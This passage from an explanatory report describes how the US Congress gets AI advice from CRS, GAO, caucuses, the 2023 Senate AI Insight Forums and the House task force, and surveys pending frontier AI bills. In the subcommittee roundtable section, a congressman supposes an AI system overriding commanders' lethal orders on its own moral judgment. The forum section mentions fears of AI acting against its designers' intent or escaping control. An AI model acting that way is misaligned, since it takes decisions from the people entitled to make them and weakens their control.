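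CRS is also neutral on risk. In the introduction, it puts AI first in a list of emerging technologies that people expect to have "substantial economic and social impacts", and describes policy as a way to increase the benefits and reduce the "expected adverse effects". It does not rank present harms against catastrophic risk there, so a staffer who wants to know which to worry about more would have to ask an analyst or someone else.

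CRS has about 596 staff and sends congressional offices about 75,000 custom responses a year, according to a machine-written summary of a hearing on Citizen Portal. If the figures are right, that is about 140 responses for each member of Congress, though some go to committees. This volume is good evidence that offices use the service, but not that they are satisfied with the answers.

Critics usually complain that CRS is slow and old-fashioned. Before the June hearing, the American Governance Institute (2026) urged the Committee on House Administration to press CRS for more timely analysis and usable data, and said CRS should become more agile and transparent while protecting work that is truly confidential. The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, said staff were beginning to expect "richer, more tailored analysis" and pointed to the companies and think tanks rushing to sell or give it to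 them, according to the committee's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

CRS has tried to use AI to work faster, so far without much success. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Because the field moves quickly, the result probably reflects older models more than current ones. CRS plans to test five more products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 fiscal year. Donfried also asked for $1.6 million a year for a specialised, confidential model and five data scientists and AI developers, which suggests that CRS lacks technical staff even for its own use of AI.

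Many staffers already use AI. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after one of her amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Donfried advised members to go to CRS first because she did not trust AI models to produce accurate analysis. She has an obvious interest in recommending her own agency, but it has tested the models.

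### How GAO studies AI

GAO mainly audits federal agencies. Brown (2026), the agency's acting head, testified in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that at least 95% of its resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law. Legal mandates take priority and make up about half of the work under way. Members request most of the rest, and GAO routinely works for the chairs or senior minority members of over 90% of standing committees. It can also start studies itself.

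GAO audits the government's use of AI by reviewing documents and interviewing officials. For a review of how agencies use generative AI, it picked 12 agencies that had reported such uses in 2023 or 2024. It read the AI use inventories that 11 of them had submitted (the Defense Department is exempt) and categorized the difficulties that all 12 reported. It then interviewed officials at the White House budget and science offices about government-wide policy.

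Unlike CRS, GAO makes recommendations. It has made over 4,000 on cybersecurity to federal agencies since 2010, and the agencies had carried out about 84% of them by August 2025. Brown also counts more than 30 provisions in the 2026 spending bills that drew on GAO's findings. No other source of advice described so far has a similar documented record, although none of the laws Brown gives as examples concerns AI.

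GAO's technology assessments describe a technology and list "policy options" with their drawbacks, without ranking them. Brown lists 44 assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title: three on generative AI, three on medicine, one on natural hazards and one on cyber security. None of the titles mentions AI agents or loss of human control.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, is the assessment closest to the current debate. According to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), from Markey's office, Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters had requested a study of potential harms, including environmental harm, nearly two years earlier. Members who request a GAO study largely decide its subject, and in this case GAO devoted half of the report to energy and water.

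GAO found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water generative AI uses. Most estimates covered only the electricity used to train models and the resulting carbon emissions. Data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022, and the International Energy Agency thought the share could reach 6% in 2026, but GAO could not say how much of this was for generative AI.

GAO identified five risks and challenges for people, including unsafe systems, whose output may be inaccurate or undesirable or may enable "malicious behavior". It also mentions lost jobs, deepfakes, false information and risks to national security. Malicious use and the national security risks come closest to catastrophic risk, but GAO's summary does not mention AI escaping human control. GAO does not claim to know how serious the five risks are. It warns that "definitive statements about these risks and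 challenges are difficult to make", because the technology changes quickly and private developers withhold key technical information.

The policy options follow from this uncertainty:

| Option | What it could involve | GAO's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Better environmental data | Developers report energy use, carbon emissions and water use | They may consider the figures proprietary |
| More efficient technology | Government encourages models and hardware that use fewer resources | Industry may resist until it understands the costs |
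| AI frameworks | Developers follow existing guides to managing risk | Internal tests and outside reviews may be costly, slow and insufficient |
| Shared practices and standards | Industry or standards bodies identify where standards would help most | Agreement takes time and resources |

For both the environment and people, GAO also lists the option of continuing current efforts. The frameworks it suggests include its own 2021 AI Accountability Framework. None of the examples would require developers to do anything. A member of Congress who already wanted mandatory reporting could use the findings to argue for it, but would have to find a specific proposal elsewhere.

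The two-year wait is harder to defend. When Markey and Peters wrote to GAO, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and companies released several generations of models before GAO answered. OTA's critics also complained that it was slow. GAO responds that it also offers quicker products. It publishes two-page summaries of new technologies, and in the 2025 fiscal year it gave members technical help more than 640 times, including briefings and comments on bills. It also holds weekly sessions for staff in a House office building, on appropriations law and on science and technology. Its other events in the past year included one on data privacy in AI. Staffers can attend these events without leaving Capitol Hill, while the boot camp requires a trip to Stanford.

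### The fight over GAO's budget

Both agencies are publicly funded, so they do not face the questions about donors that the fellowships do, but their funding depends on the politicians they serve. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), except those for the Senate draft, which come from Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026).

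| Agency | 2026 funding | 2027 request | House committee's bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | $136.1 million | $140.1 million | $139.7 million | – |
| GAO | $811.9 million | $860.1 million | $611.9 million | $860 million |

In 2025 House Republicans proposed a larger cut that would have reduced GAO's budget by roughly half, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The same bill would have cut the Library of Congress's budget by about 10%, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Neither cut became law. GAO would lose 1,000 employees under the smaller cut now before Congress, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter from the watchdog group that also criticised Horizon. The two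 chambers have not yet agreed on the cut, and the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

GAO's work on AI could shrink because of a dispute that has little to do with technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replies that an arm of Congress has no authority over it. The House bill would also require GAO's head to get Congress's permission before suing over withheld funds. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

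Even without a cut, both agencies are stretched. GAO's budget has been flat since 2024, and even with the increase it has requested, it could fund only 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of 2024. The Library of Congress has about 3,100 posts, down from over 5,000 in the early 1990s, according to *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (Newlen, 2026). Newlen, the acting librarian, wants money for an AI platform that would include a model for CRS, trained on legislative data.

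### The AI caucuses

The AI caucuses have no budget. John Delaney and Pete Olson founded the House group, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, in 2017, and Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman founded the Senate's in 2019. The House caucus lists Democrats Donald Beyer and Doris Matsui and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte as its leaders. Heinrich now leads the Senate caucus with Mike Rounds, and both helped host the 2023 forums.

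A caucus has no research staff either. The House register, the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), lists a contact for each caucus leader, and that contact works in the leader's own office. Whoever arranges an AI briefing therefore does it on top of a full-time job, unless the office has a fellow to spare, as Heinrich's and Rounds's did in 2023, so it is much easier to let an outside group find the speakers.

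In an early House project, AI Across America, the Congressional AI Caucus aimed to bring AI education, training and research to communities around the country. The caucus launched it under its previous leaders, Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez. In *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*, it promised a series of forums with experts from different disciplines, regions and social backgrounds, and named SeedAI, a nonprofit policy organisation, as its partner. Such an arrangement costs taxpayers little, but it gives the partner a say in whom members hear, and there is no public equivalent of the travel form that Stanford must file.

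The House caucus says its purpose is to inform policymakers about the "technological, economic, and social impacts" of AI and to make sure that rapid innovation benefits Americans "as fully as possible". Its mission statement does not mention present harms or catastrophic risk.

Members can also hear experts through their committees, which have staff and legal powers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable in 2026 on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who introduce AI at large companies. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI pornography. Yassamin Ansari raised energy use, the climate and the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action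 because it judged the action immoral.

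## The 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

Four senators hosted nine closed meetings on AI, called the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The hosts were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They invited about 170 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. Unlike Stanford's boot camp, the forums were mainly for senators, though staff could attend.

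### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

At a typical hearing, witnesses read opening statements and members then question them for five minutes each, often about different issues. In a June 2023 speech at the think tank CSIS (CSIS, 2023), Schumer said AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time this process produced a law. He wanted experts who disagreed to sit around a table and look for common ground, doing "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. AI also falls outside any single committee's remit, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), which sets out the four hosts' conclusions.

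Schumer said Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch". The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* disputes this, because Congress, the White House and federal agencies had already taken several steps on AI.

The hosts chose the guests. Schumer opened each forum and questioned the experts, who answered and challenged one another while the other senators listened. The first forum lasted most of a day, and later ones lasted two or three hours. The public could not attend, but many guests submitted written statements, which the hosts published.

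| Date (2023) | Subject | People on the official list |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as health care and lending | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
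| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

These lists contain 174 entries but only 169 people, since five people attended twice. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), written for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists attendances that add up to 165. The difference comes from the opening forum, for which the official list includes a second representative from each of nine organisations, including Meta and Google.

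Miller also published a count by sector for the first six forums. Of the 108 participants, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which she counts as including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. The mix varied a lot between forums. Around 60% of the guests at the opening forum were well-known figures from technology companies, while a third of those at the workforce forum came from unions. Miller thought the national security forum was the least balanced of the nine, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests.

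### The opening forum

The executives at the forum on 13 September included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Bill Gates and Anthropic's Jack Clark also attended. Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main union federation), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild represented labour. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of the Latino organisation UnidosUS represented civil rights groups. Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who both study the faults of AI systems, were among the few researchers.

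Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, according to his account in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He took this as a message that Congress had to act. But a company that wanted light rules and a union that wanted strict ones could both have said yes. The guests disagreed about how to regulate AI, with some wanting a new agency and others preferring to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

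Gates talked about feeding the hungry, other guests raised "doomsday scenarios", and one said AI innovation needed $32 billion. More than 65 senators attended, by Miller's count. Several worried that the forum would lead nowhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

Later forums had narrower subjects and more specific disputes. At the fifth, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that AI would make it easier to trick Black voters into staying home. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that laws already cover much voter intimidation, whatever the technology. At the seventh, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right to one's own voice and likeness, while the Motion Picture Association worried about free speech.

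### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum was the only one devoted to catastrophic risk. Seven of its 17 guests came from companies or investment firms, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Andrew Ng. Four were academics: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renée Cummings and Alexander Titus. The other six came from think tanks, nonprofits and the AFL-CIO. All but two guests filed written statements, according to the Office of Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

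Schumer began by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence would turn out disastrously or well for humanity. One guest told Axios that the answers were "all over the place", and some people declined to give any (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, told Miller afterwards that his p(doom) was in double digits. He thought the exact number mattered little, because even the odds of Russian roulette would be unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that people will decide what happens, so forecasting it like the weather misses the point. He and Bengio had signed an open letter that March asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months.

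Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was much less worried. She grouped the danger with other unproven ones, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, head of the nonprofit Fidutam, wanted Congress to deal first with discrimination and disinformation, which he thought could grow into catastrophic risks. If so, work on present harms would also help guard against later ones, but it would do little about Bourgon's worry that systems might act in ways their designers never intended.

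Russell said the people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, and he was surprised that the senators had invited them. No list of the answers is public, so outsiders can't check his claim about financial interests. He also thought it illogical that many guests saw no risk when nobody claimed to know how to keep such systems under control.

The second hour was about solutions, though some guests wanted more time for them. The official summary records agreement on more research and on standard baselines for assessing risk. Schumer told reporters that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected. Apart from the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attended any of the session.

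### Closed doors and invited executives

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the opening forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why even the press had to stay outside. Senators could not ask questions at that forum. Critics also objected to the guest list. By the second forum the hosts had invited 43 people, and the director and actor Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of them, Stiehm, was an artist.

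The hosts defended the closed doors as a way to get an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom talk to one another. There is some evidence that this worked. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor at the fourth forum, found the discussion more concrete than President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier. But the free format also gave a lot of speaking time to Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, while Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, did not get a second chance to speak about discrimination by banks.

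Schumer answered the complaint about industry by saying he had put together "a very balanced group" that included sceptics from labour and civil rights organisations, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. His description is hard to reconcile with the opening guest list, though Stoyanovich, who had been unhappy with that list, thought later forums were more diverse.

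Schumer said the senators' job was to "listen and learn" before committees took over, but committees were holding public hearings on AI while the forums took place, including one the day before the first forum. Senators could question witnesses at those hearings, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman were together at the closed forum.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The hosts published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, and to reach that level as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and every guest at the innovation forum had endorsed it. The hosts also asked for emergency funding to close the gap, covering research, chips and the US AI Safety Institute, as well as defence projects.

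On regulation, the roadmap mostly "encourages" committees to consider, explore or develop something. It asks companies to test their systems and withhold any that fall short of industry standards. It also suggests that committees base rules on a system's capabilities and determine when the government should require tests before release.

The roadmap addresses catastrophic risk by asking committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then devise a policy. It also asks them to decide when an AI system would be so powerful that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear secrets. These are substantial ideas, but the roadmap does not name a threshold, an agency or a deadline for them, whereas its spending plan includes a figure.

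Krishna, a guest at the opening forum, promised that IBM would help "bring this roadmap to life", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Wiley, another guest at that forum, called it "scant on details", especially on preventing harm, in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, said the roadmap's proposals were no substitute for enforceable law. According to Lawfare, Schumer replied that he had meant the roadmap only to inform committees, not to be legislation, and that the committees might produce bills the Senate could pass by the end of the year.

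On 20 May the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth). According to Axios' *Shadow AI report released* (2024), they argued that a process with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public and make existing harms worse. They wanted lawmakers to start with civil society and give real power to the communities AI affects. The report criticises the roadmap for committing public money to innovation without a plan for how it would serve the public.

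The shadow report also objects that the forum on high-impact uses had no critics of law enforcement technology. This is slightly overstated, since a labour leader there challenged Ton-That over the use of facial recognition to unmask protesters. The report's criticism of the roadmap is better supported, because the roadmap mentions present harms often but makes few firm commitments to address them.

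### The House task force

The House used a task force on AI instead. In February 2024, its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members from the relevant committees, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was co-chair.

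The members of the House task force met more than 100 experts over several months (Claims Journal, *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility*, 2024). Their report of 17 December 2024 has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). It favours "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", which means fitting rules to each area where people use AI (Fox News, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*). The members said their report was "not the final word on AI" and left many important issues only partly explored. It is far more detailed than the Senate's roadmap, but it also left legislation for later.

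### From the forums to Stanford

Only two speakers at Stanford's 2026 boot camp, Huang and Raji, are on the forum lists, both for the opening forum. Clark attended that forum a month after speaking at the 2023 camp. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, attended the seventh forum. A photograph in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet shows her on stage at the 2024 camp.

None of HAI's leaders attended a forum, but the roadmap recommends that Congress authorise and fund a project they have worked on, the National AI Research Resource. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data. Fei-Fei Li served on the project's federal task force, and Russell Wald co-wrote a 2021 publication about it.

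Rounds's adviser Joel Burke and Obernolte's aide Will Burns were also on the 2026 list of participants, though Burke's biography doesn't mention the forums. Burns had helped draft and negotiate the House task force's report, so he had more experience of AI policy than most participants.

Huang has since faced the kind of questioning that the opening forum did not allow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at hearings in December 2026, members of both parties asked him about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, and Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia sent to Megaspeed.

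### Three proposals, no law

Committees have been busier lately. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most advanced models:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main provisions |
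|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

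All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Maloy is the only Republican formally supporting any of them. Obernolte sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, which Trahan co-sponsored, and said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

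On catastrophic risk, these proposals go well beyond the roadmap, but there is no evidence that the forums led to them, and none of the five sponsors was a senator in 2023. None of the proposals is law, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
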